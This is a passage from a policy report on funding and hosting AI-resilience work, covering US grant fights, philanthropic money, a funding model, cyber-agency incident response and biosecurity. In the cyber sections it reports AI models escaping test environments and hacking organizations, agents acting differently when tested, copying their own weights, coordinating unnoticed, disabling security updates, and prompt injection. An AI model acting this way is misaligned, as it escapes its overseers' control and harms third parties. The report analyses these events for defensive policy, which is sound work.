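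These spending figures don't measure how much the money improved preparedness. GAO found that the health department does not collect or analyze information on whether states can do what its guidance describes, such as laboratory testing at scale. The hospital grants now require a cybersecurity support plan, so money that has lost value over the years must also cover work closely related to AI resilience.

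### Canceled grants and the courts

FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, stopped a named program much faster than Congress could have. Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities was its largest program for reducing damage before disasters strike. In April 2025, FEMA canceled the program's 2024 funding round, according to NEMA (2025), the association of state emergency-management directors. FEMA refused to pay for projects it had selected but not yet awarded, and said undistributed money would return to the federal disaster fund or the Treasury.

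Twenty states sued, and in August a federal court temporarily barred the administration from redirecting the money. In December, the court ordered FEMA to reverse the cancellation. But on March 6, 2026, eleven months after the cancellation, 23 states went back to court to get FEMA to open the funding round, arguing that it had not complied with the order (NEMA, 2026). FEMA said a shutdown of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had left it short of staff to process funding notices.

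States also went to court over two grant programs for general preparedness, the Homeland Security Grant Program and the Emergency Management Performance Grants. One court struck down conditions that tied grants to immigration enforcement. In December 2025, a court in Rhode Island ruled against FEMA's reallocation of the grant money, and another in Oregon struck down a rule that gave states only one year to spend it. FEMA appealed the decisions on the immigration conditions and the one-year limit. An agency can weaken a program with such a limit without cutting its funding, because a state cannot easily hire staff or complete a large project within a year.

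Congress had also cut many of these grants for fiscal year 2024 and kept the cuts in 2025, although a House committee voted that June to restore much of the money.

The program's name and separate budget line helped the states fight its cancellation, because they knew what they had lost and could take a cancellation memo to a judge. If FEMA had quietly moved staff away from disaster mitigation funded from its base budget, the states would have had much less to challenge. A dedicated AI program with money for every state might find similar defenders, but a small office in the capital probably would not.

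### When the host runs short

A budget crisis at a host agency can end its AI work, even if the crisis has nothing to do with AI. For fiscal year 2026, the president proposed cutting CDC and its sister agency to 53 percent below their 2024 funding, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. Congress instead gave CDC a core budget of $9.227 billion, only 0.2 percent less than the year before. The administration then proposed $5.485 billion for 2027, a cut of about 41 percent that would eliminate some programs but only move others to different agencies. A cut that large would threaten even an excellent team working on AI-assisted pathogens.

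An agency can also lose its capacity while keeping most of its budget. The administration cut thousands of jobs across federal public health agencies in 2025, according to Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news*. An AI analyst whose job is still funded can do little about a suspicious outbreak if the laboratory staff and field investigators are gone.

Spreading AI work among several agencies protects it less than it seems to. In 2025 and 2026, American cyber, health and emergency agencies all lost staff or grants under the same administration. The Homeland Security shutdown continued while politicians argued about immigration policy, and it delayed money for flood protection. A general shutdown would also disrupt a dedicated AI office, but a dispute about vaccines or immigration would be less likely to stop its work.

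### Pledges and donations

International funding for climate adaptation is an example of a government pledge that nobody can enforce. At a 2021 summit in Glasgow, rich countries agreed to double their 2019 adaptation funding for developing countries to $40 billion by 2025. The 2024 total was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion, only about $1 billion more than in 2023, according to a UN Environment Programme report summarized in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Countries could still meet the 2025 goal, partly because development banks probably increased their financing.

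Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, roughly ten times what they got in 2024. In 2025, governments called for tripling the support by 2035, but even this would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the need after inflation. *Adaptation finance gap* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) put the 2023 total at $26 billion, down from $28 billion, but it seems to count the money differently from the following year's report, so the two reports' totals can't be compared directly. Such a pledge can fail without any parliament voting against it, because each country can give less than its share. The total for 2024 came out only in November 2026.

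Philanthropic money for AI resilience is newer and comes largely from one donor. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

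The amount for AI resilience is much smaller. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the program, wrote that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in such grants. He includes work on making AI models themselves safer, so not all of this money helps society cope with systems already in use. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases combined, but it has not said how it will divide the money.

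The foundation's wealth is a weak guarantee of lasting support. Its reported $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to more, so an accident that damaged the company could shrink the fund just as the need for it grew. The foundation's board can also change priorities without a public vote. A host agency that relied on the foundation might hesitate to criticize OpenAI, which would be a serious problem if one of its models had caused an incident.

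Some large commitments come as products and services instead of cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September 2026 to protect essential services, provided as subsidized access to its cyber products, training, technical support and partnerships. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the British government put £100 million into the laboratory, and the two companies added up to £200 million in credits and access to models. These gifts can be valuable, particularly to hospitals that could not otherwise afford good security tools. But a hospital cannot use AI credits to pay nurses to rehearse a week without computers, and the companies set the prices that determine what the credits are worth.

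### A model of two programs

A simple model shows when durable funding makes up for a slower start. All its figures are invented and leave out inflation. A dedicated program gets $100 million in its first year, and each year after that there is a 20 percent chance that the government ends it for good. A mainstreamed program has no such risk, but only $70 million reaches its purpose in the first year, and this amount erodes by 5 percent a year. After *n* years, the expected totals in millions of dollars are:

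- Dedicated: 100 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹) = 500 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)
- Mainstreamed: 70 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 1,400 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Years | Dedicated ($ million) | Mainstreamed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 244 | 200 |
| 5 | 336 | 317 |
| 6 | 369 | 371 |
| 10 | 446 | 562 |

The mainstreamed program has the higher expected payment from the fourth year, when it is $60 million against the dedicated program's $51 million, but its expected total does not catch up until the sixth. The dedicated program is also riskier, because it gets either $100 million or nothing in any year. It has a 20 percent chance of ending after one year and a 41 percent chance of still running in its fifth.

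Changing one assumption at a time moves the year in which the mainstreamed program's total overtakes the other:

| Assumption | Year of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 6 |
| Yearly chance of ending: 10% | 19 |
| Yearly chance of ending: 15% | 9 |
| Yearly chance of ending: 30% | 4 |
| First-year mainstreamed money: $50 million | 13 |
| First-year mainstreamed money: $60 million | 9 |
| First-year mainstreamed money: $80 million | 4 |
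| Yearly erosion: none | 5 |
| Yearly erosion: 10% | 10 |
| Yearly erosion: 15% | Never |

Halving the chance that the dedicated program ends has the largest effect of any change that still lets the mainstreamed program overtake it. The timing also depends heavily on how much money the host spends on the intended purpose at the start. If the host spends $10 million less, the mainstreamed program overtakes three years later, the same delay as lowering the dedicated program's chance of ending from 20 to 15 percent. Erosion has to be severe to matter as much, and without any erosion the mainstreamed program overtakes only a year earlier.

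There is little evidence for which values are realistic. A 20 percent chance of ending each year implies an average life of five years, and Rotterdam's climate bureau kept its original form for about four. The $70 million can be compared with European climate spending. European auditors judged that at least a third of the amount reported for 2014 to 2020 was not really climate spending. If an agency hosting AI risk work relabeled old work to the same degree, at most about $67 million of a nominal $100 million would go to its intended purpose.

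The American health grants fit neither program in the model. If they had faced a 20 percent chance of ending each year, they would have had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 22 budget decisions. A $100 million earmark that shrank at the grants' rate of 3 percent a year would deliver about $875 million over ten years, far more than either program. But researchers can follow these grants for two decades only because the grants survived, so they are little evidence of how long a typical earmark lasts.

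The basic model also leaves out crises in the host's budget. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that such a crisis would permanently halve the money for AI work, the mainstreamed program would overtake the dedicated one in the tenth year instead of the sixth. A government should therefore consider the host's finances as well as its skills before giving it the work.

### How far ahead to plan

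With the original figures, durability favors mainstreaming only if the government plans at least six years ahead. Some forecasters expect AI to change the world sooner. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a government may have only a few years to prepare, and the money a mainstreamed program would deliver in its eighth year could come too late.

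Such forecasts may be wrong. Before that update, even the author who expected AI to replace top researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029, and since the forecast has changed so much, it could change back. The forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, not when society will stop needing protection from it. Hospitals will still need backups and recovery drills after AI surpasses human experts, and may need them more.

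A government does not have to pick one forecast. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that only the first three years of spending will matter and an even chance that all ten will. The expected useful spending is then:

- Dedicated: 0.5 × 244 + 0.5 × 446 = $345 million
- Mainstreamed: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 562 = $381 million

Mainstreaming is the better choice unless the chance of a short horizon exceeds about 72 percent. Compared with the dedicated program, it gains about $115 million if the horizon is long and loses about $44 million if it is short. If each dollar does twice as much good in the short case, because the danger is closer and there has been less preparation for it, the threshold falls to about 57 percent.

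The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent concerns what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, not when hospitals must be ready, so it is not an estimate of this chance. The calculation also assumes that both programs turn money into protection equally fast. A host agency that needed four years to start building, as Enschede did, would have spent three years of AI money without putting any measures in place.

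## Cyber agencies as hosts

The case for giving AI resilience work to an existing body is strongest for cyber agencies. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network creates much the same work for them as a human intruder. Defenses that stop the agent also stop ordinary criminals, which is why the $40 million hospital upgrade in the earlier example was worth buying. The agencies also have response procedures and industry contacts that a new office would need years to build. The US government has been trying to add AI incidents to this system since July 2025.

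### How responders handle an intrusion

The standard American guide to incident response is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Robert Saul, who runs the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, listed the guide's traditional phases in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, a set of abstracts for a workshop. In a hospital they would look like this:

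1. Preparation: staff list the hospital's computers and accounts, store backups offline, decide who may shut down what, and rehearse.
2. Detection and analysis: monitoring software flags something odd, such as a nurse's account copying thousands of files at night, and analysts work out which machines the intruder has reached.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery: staff cut off the affected machines, remove the intruder's software, replace stolen passwords and restore data from backups. When the New Mexico health system told employees to unplug every desktop, it was containing the attack.
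4. Post-incident activity: the hospital works out how the intruder got in and changes its defenses.

The victim and its contractors do most of this, with warnings and some technical help from the national cyber agency.

These steps still apply when the attacker is an AI agent, but there is less time for each. A hospital whose analysts review alerts the next morning is unlikely to stop an agent that crosses its network in minutes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued guidance on this problem, as Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* on December 3. Containing intrusions faster is demanding, but it is part of the work cyber agencies already do.

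### When the failing part is a model or an agent

Cyber agencies fit less well when an AI system is the victim or the cause of an incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories for these incidents. In the first, someone compromises an AI system, for instance by stealing the model or by hiding instructions in text that the system will read (prompt injection). In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. An AI-run attack on a hospital belongs in the second category from the developer's point of view, because a criminal is misusing a model, but the hospital would call it a cyberattack.

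Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent schedule operations, and the agent starts canceling them. An attacker may have secretly given it instructions, or it may have misinterpreted its goal. The agent has permission to change the schedule, so the monitoring software classifies the cancellations as normal activity by an authorized account.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, described four weak points in the usual response to such a case. The first warning may appear in the model's reasoning, which ordinary monitoring does not cover. Containment means withdrawing the agent's permissions, since disconnecting part of the network may not stop it. Recovery requires both repaired software and evidence that the agent is under proper control again. Because an agent can act differently when given the same task twice, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened unless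 someone recorded the model's version, inputs and settings beforehand.

Saul added that containment involves awkward choices. Staff can stop the agent mid-task, return to an earlier version of the model, or cut off the documents it consults while other systems still depend on them. Stopping the scheduling agent halfway could leave surgeons with one list of patients and the wards with another. The engineers who understand the model may never have taken part in an incident response.

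Lambros argued that the old cycle still applies, and Saul wrote that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline." Both speakers work for companies that sell products or services to organizations using AI, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. But their advice is specific enough to test. In slides for the same workshop, Saul (2026) told organizations to list the accounts and keys that each AI system uses, map its data, write down how it fails, and decide in advance which parts they can isolate without stopping essential work. A cyber agency could teach hospitals to do this without running an AI laboratory, but it could not tell them why a model behaved as it did, which may take the developer's help.

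### From the AI Action Plan to the ten practices

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mainstreaming by adding AI incident response to the existing doctrine and best practices of government and industry, so that a failing AI system would do as little damage as possible to critical services. It told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to build AI into response standards and response teams' technical capabilities, including "fly-away kits," the portable equipment that responders take to a victim. It also called for revising CISA's response playbooks for federal agencies so that security chiefs would consult the officials in charge of AI. This is the weaker form of directed mainstreaming, because an action plan cannot appropriate money for the tasks it assigns.

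CISA had already held two exercises with companies in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure took part in the second, which tested a draft playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents. These exercises are closer to a policy outcome than most of what followed, but they predate the Action Plan and so are not a result of it.

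On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners intended the guidance for anyone who designs, supplies or operates such agents. They recommended using agents only for low-risk tasks, never giving them unrestricted access, and requiring human approval for actions that would be hard to reverse. They also advised operators to isolate risky agents, maintain the ability to restore an earlier version, and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

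The six agencies wrote that organizations should handle AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks rather than through dedicated programs. They reasoned that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems," which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

The agencies' own examples partly undercut this. In one, an insider slips a request to delete the firewall's logs into a routine instruction for an agent that installs software updates, and the agent's permissions allow it to comply. Tighter permissions would prevent this, so the old framework works here. In another, an agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require restarts. No one attacked the system, and the agent achieved its goal as written. The agencies also warned that agents may behave differently when someone is testing them, that security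 tools for agents have gaps, and that rules designed for people do not always suit machines. An ordinary security team could limit the damage from such an agent but would struggle to judge whether it was safe to restart.

NIST held its workshop two weeks later, on May 14. Raunak and Cihon told participants that NIST planned to begin with two projects, one to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI systems and the other to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term the Trump administration now prefers for AI.) The workshop imposed no requirements. NIST published its report on November 2, more than 15 months after the Action Plan, and left for future work both updating SP 800-61 and settling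 which duties fall to the companies that develop, deploy and use models. The same problem of ownership, among city departments rather than global companies, delayed Amsterdam's paving.

By then AI companies had given agencies a more urgent reason to act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices.

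NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices follow the familiar cycle:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff and drills |
| Detect | Watching for unexpected activity; protecting the monitoring itself |
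| Respond | Keeping evidence; shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Checking containment before the agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected; notifying the government; informing the public |

Some of the advice is new to cybersecurity. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, watch for ways an agent could copy its own model, and limit communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate unnoticed. They should also give outside victims a way to report incidents. The agencies cautioned against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified to Congress that this practice had become normal in the industry.

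The three agencies also define a new kind of event, the "control incident," in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions break the limits on its task or weaken human oversight. The term identifies an event by the AI system that caused it, whereas "cybersecurity incident" identifies one by the computer system it targets. An escaped agent that hacks a company causes both, but an agent that makes unauthorized payments or moves machinery could cause a control incident without any cyberattack. The definition excludes agents that follow a criminal's orders, so the new practices do not cover the AI-run ransomware attacks that hospitals have most reason to fear.

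In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has merit because the practices are mostly instructions for developers. If an escaped agent entered a hospital's systems, the developer could call the hospital under the eighth practice, but the hospital would otherwise have to rely on its ordinary response plan. The practices are most useful for containing a model at its developer, which cyber agencies cannot do alone.

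NIST and the NSA each wrote their parts of the most detailed American product for AI incidents through an AI center added to the older agency. The product is therefore poor evidence that ordinary cyber staff could have written it alone.

### What the attempt has produced

Apart from the 2024 exercises, nearly everything in this sequence is a policy output.

| Step | Who should act | What it asks for | Force | Result so far |
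|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises, 2024 | AI companies, infrastructure operators, CISA | Rehearsing cooperation | Voluntary | A small outcome, older than the Action Plan |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | NIST, CISA and other agencies | AI in standards, playbooks and response teams | Presidential policy without its own funding | Output |
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Makers and users of AI agents | Limited access, isolation, tested response plans | Voluntary | Output |
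| NIST workshop and report, May and November 2026 | Nobody yet | Ideas for later guidance | None | Output |
| Ten practices, October 2026 | Mainly AI developers | Controls, drills, shutdown, reporting | Voluntary | Output |

Companies may have adopted parts of this advice. Many probably limited their agents' access before anyone told them to, and a developer whose model has just hacked a third party has its own reasons to improve its tests. But companies don't have to follow voluntary guidance or disclose whether they do, so outsiders cannot tell how many have adopted the advice or which did so because of the guidance. Johnson named no company that had committed to the ten practices when they came out.

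Better incident records would help. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity for the NIST workshop. She found that the AI records often rely on second-hand accounts and leave out basic facts about the system that failed. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure, along with a confidential way to submit reports.

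### Placing an AI incident on the severity scale

When several hospitals are under cyberattack, officials have to decide whether the event needs a national response. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, sets out how federal agencies work together. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took public comments until February 14, 2025. In late 2026, Matthews still described the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

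Under the draft, the FBI would lead the investigation and act against the attacker, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyze the threat. A joint group would coordinate them during a major incident. The draft grades incidents on six levels:

| Level | Color | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
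| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable effect expected on national security, public safety or the economy, among other areas |
| 4 | Red | Significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

The scale grades consequences, so it can cover an attack by an AI agent without any change. A two-day disruption like the one in New Mexico would probably be level 2 or 3. An agent that shut down most of a state's hospitals for a week would warrant level 4 or 5. Read literally, level 5 could also apply to an attack that put one hospital's patients in immediate danger, although nobody would expect that to trigger the response planned for a national emergency.

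Officials will struggle when they must predict consequences from the behavior of an agent they don't understand. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters one small company's network. Its known effects justify level 1, but level 3 might be safer if it can copy itself and is looking for more computers. The developer may be the only one who knows whether it can copy itself. Human attackers are unpredictable too, but responders have decades of experience with what criminal groups usually do next.

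Other AI incidents may not fit on the scale. If the scheduling agent cancels hundreds of operations by mistake, patients could suffer as much as in a ransomware attack, but officials might not class the event as a cyber incident. An escape that a developer stops in time would be level 0 or go unrecorded, even though it might reveal more about future danger than a dozen ordinary intrusions. The ten practices include setting severity criteria for control incidents and near misses, but a proper scoring system is left to future work. Until developers' criteria are linked to the scale, an official deciding whether to call the FBI may not know what a developer's most serious category means.

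### CISA as a host in late 2026

CISA is a weaker host than it was in January 2025, when it had about 3,400 employees. It lost roughly a third of them within the year, while the White House proposed cutting nearly $500 million from its budget of about $3 billion. It was still rebuilding in October 2026, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency with fewer people and no fewer ordinary incidents is likely to drop work that nobody measures, which for now includes preparing for rogue agents.

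CISA published a four-year strategy that month, amid continued scrutiny of its budget. The strategy has three pillars, "defend, harden, prevail," and begins with a review of whether the agency's existing capabilities are good enough (Starks, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, 2026). The review and progress reports are to take a year. The strategy mentions AI only briefly (Geller, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, 2026).

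In a November 2 memo, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, set the agency's goals for fiscal year 2027, which include understanding how failures in one kind of infrastructure endanger another, disrupting significant threats and reducing widespread weaknesses (Geller, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, 2026). The memo also used terms from military planning to list what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, 2026).

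An agency that had absorbed AI risk could have written this strategy, but so could one that was ignoring AI. A defender of mainstreaming could welcome these documents, since an AI-run attack on hospitals fits all the memo's goals and an agency that has absorbed a new risk would not need to keep naming it. Better evidence that an agency had absorbed the risk would be a named official with staff hours reserved for AI incidents, or a response team that had practiced stopping an agent in a hospital's network.

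On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Working with infrastructure operators is one of CISA's main jobs, so the task force could bypass the agency that already has those relationships, or leave operators unsure whom to call.

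CISA also depends on companies to tell it what they see. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguish between sharing information and reporting incidents (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Companies and governments share information continuously so that everyone can learn and prevent harm, whereas an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither arrangement has been secure in the United States:

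- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share details of threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and when Congress revived it that November, the extension ran only to January 30, 2026.
- A grant program that helps state and local governments pay for cybersecurity lapsed on the same day and got the same short extension. Public hospitals and small towns are among those least able to replace such money.
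- A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In November 2026 the rule that would put it into effect was still waiting for White House review, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA has meanwhile added fields to its reporting form for the attacker's techniques.

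The first two lapses came with a government shutdown and were unrelated to AI. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees in December that Congress must "shore up our institutions" before the situation gets worse. The record since 2025 supports him, though he leads a cybersecurity center at a policy institute and could be expected to favor stronger cyber institutions.

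### Mandatory reporting in Europe

The European Union has gone further in making cooperation with host agencies compulsory. Under its NIS2 directive, larger hospitals and other essential services must warn a national authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. National authorities can fine organizations that do not comply. The duty depends on the disruption or damage an incident causes, so it covers AI-run attacks even though the directive predates them.

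The United States has this kind of rule in law but has not yet put it into effect. Binding rules can also be delayed, and most EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law. An incident report is useful only if a response team uses it to help the victim or warn other potential victims.

Europe sends only some incident reports to its cyber agencies. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and disrupted a hospital, the hospital and the developer would report to different offices. Each office would have only part of the information, and the response would depend on how quickly they shared it.

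### How much warning defenders get

Cyber agencies often have months to prepare before dangerous AI abilities become widely available. The most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker's access. Later, someone releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with similar abilities. The research group Epoch AI put the delay for cybersecurity at six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026).

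That is short compared with the time governments have taken over the documents in this section. Taking the gap as 6.5 months:

| Process | Duration | Number of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan to NIST workshop | 10 months | 1.5 |
| CISA's review of its capabilities | 12 months | 1.8 |
| AI Action Plan to NIST's workshop report | 15 months | 2.3 |
| Draft response plan, still unfinished | 23 months | 3.5 |
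| Second to third revision of SP 800-61 | About 13 years | 24 |

The last row comes from a history of the NIST guide in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, which dates the revisions to 2012 and 2025. The row is a little unfair to NIST, because general principles should not change twice a year, and the guide now directs readers to online resources for details on applying it. But if only closed models had a hacking ability when CISA began its yearlong review, a downloadable model would probably have it before the review ended.

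Defenders cannot use the whole gap either. Suppose testers need a month after a model's release to find out what it can do, and the cyber agency needs another month to turn that into a warning. Hospitals then have four to five months, which is enough to install a patch, change permissions or rehearse a shutdown, but may not be enough to replace an old network. If the agency could test the model two months before release, hospitals would have six to seven months. Early access to models would therefore help hospitals more than faster editing of the warnings.

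The gap is also an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, and a single release can change it. Even before open models catch up, criminals can misuse closed ones, as GAO's chatbot test showed, and thieves could steal a model's weights.

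## Health and biosecurity agencies as hosts

Doctors treat an infected patient much the same way whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker using an AI model. Health agencies can therefore limit much of the harm from an AI-assisted outbreak by doing their ordinary work well. They are less useful in the months before anyone falls ill, when an attacker may be asking a model for help and ordering genetic material.

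### Defenses that work whatever the origin

Most laboratory tests look for a particular pathogen, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and analysts look for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. They could find an engineered virus this way without suspecting that anyone had engineered it. Sherwood Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard, August 2026) recommends expanding wastewater monitoring and metagenomic sequencing, and paying for both from a multiyear trust fund.

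The effectiveness of protective equipment depends even less on a pathogen's origin. A respirator traps particles according to their size and other physical properties, so a change in a virus's genes has little effect on how well it works. In buildings, ventilation and filters also remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate many kinds of microbe, though these systems don't help much against a disease that spreads through food or water. Building owners install them, usually under codes that health agencies do not write, so a health agency may be able to do little more than advise.

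Vaccines and drugs are a partial exception, because a stockpiled drug may fail against a pathogen that someone has altered, with or without AI. Sherwood Randall therefore recommends prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and production methods that manufacturers can adapt quickly.

This work needs epidemiologists, sequencing specialists, nurses and ventilation engineers, but very few people who know how language models work. Staff who work on one disease can also switch to another, as Nigeria's polio workers did when Ebola reached the country.

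### Defenses that depend on AI's part

DNA screening, reports from AI developers and controls on biological models are meant to stop an attack before an outbreak begins. These measures require officials to know what AI systems can do.

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity. AI makes the comparison harder because a model might design a sequence that works like a dangerous one without resembling it. NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss such designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Suppliers could instead judge a sequence by its probable function, but someone would have to update the method as design models improve.

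An AI developer may notice a user seeking dangerous help long before a hospital sees a patient. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its models' biology safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not say that they intended harm. A biosafety official could probably judge such a case better than the company or the police.

A health agency would need to know which pathogen was involved in a user's conversations with an AI system and roughly where the user was, so that laboratories could check whether their tests would detect the pathogen. It would seldom need to read the conversations themselves. It would also need rules on what a company may disclose and a named official to receive the information.

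Combining developers' reports with flagged DNA orders would make both more useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that one flagged order in 10,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and that such a person is 200 times as likely as other flagged customers to have lost an AI account for seeking forbidden help with biology. A customer who appeared in both records would have about a 2 percent chance of planning an attack, compared with 0.01 percent for a flagged order alone. Investigators could follow up the matches, but about 49 of every 50 matched customers would be innocent, so the rules would also have to protect legitimate researchers.

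Controls on biological models mostly concern systems trained on genetic or protein data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that this limits the model's ability to design pathogens. But if a model's weights are public, a user may be able to train it further on the missing data.

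American policy leaves most of this computational work unrestricted. In July 2026, the White House released a policy on high-risk life sciences research that covers plans to make dangerous pathogens from computer designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of design models, unless the work involves an "entity of concern," such as a country of concern.

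### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a type common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

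The main test was whether participants could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance.

The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models helped less with assembling DNA, often suggesting wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

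The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the main test. Because so few people did, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 to about 12 percent. It had about a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

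The trial did not require participants to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, which would be hard for a real attacker. But the participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might get more from a model by recognizing its mistakes. The trial also measured average performance, while a government has to worry about the few most capable attackers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

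### Anthropic's thresholds and two readings of the risk

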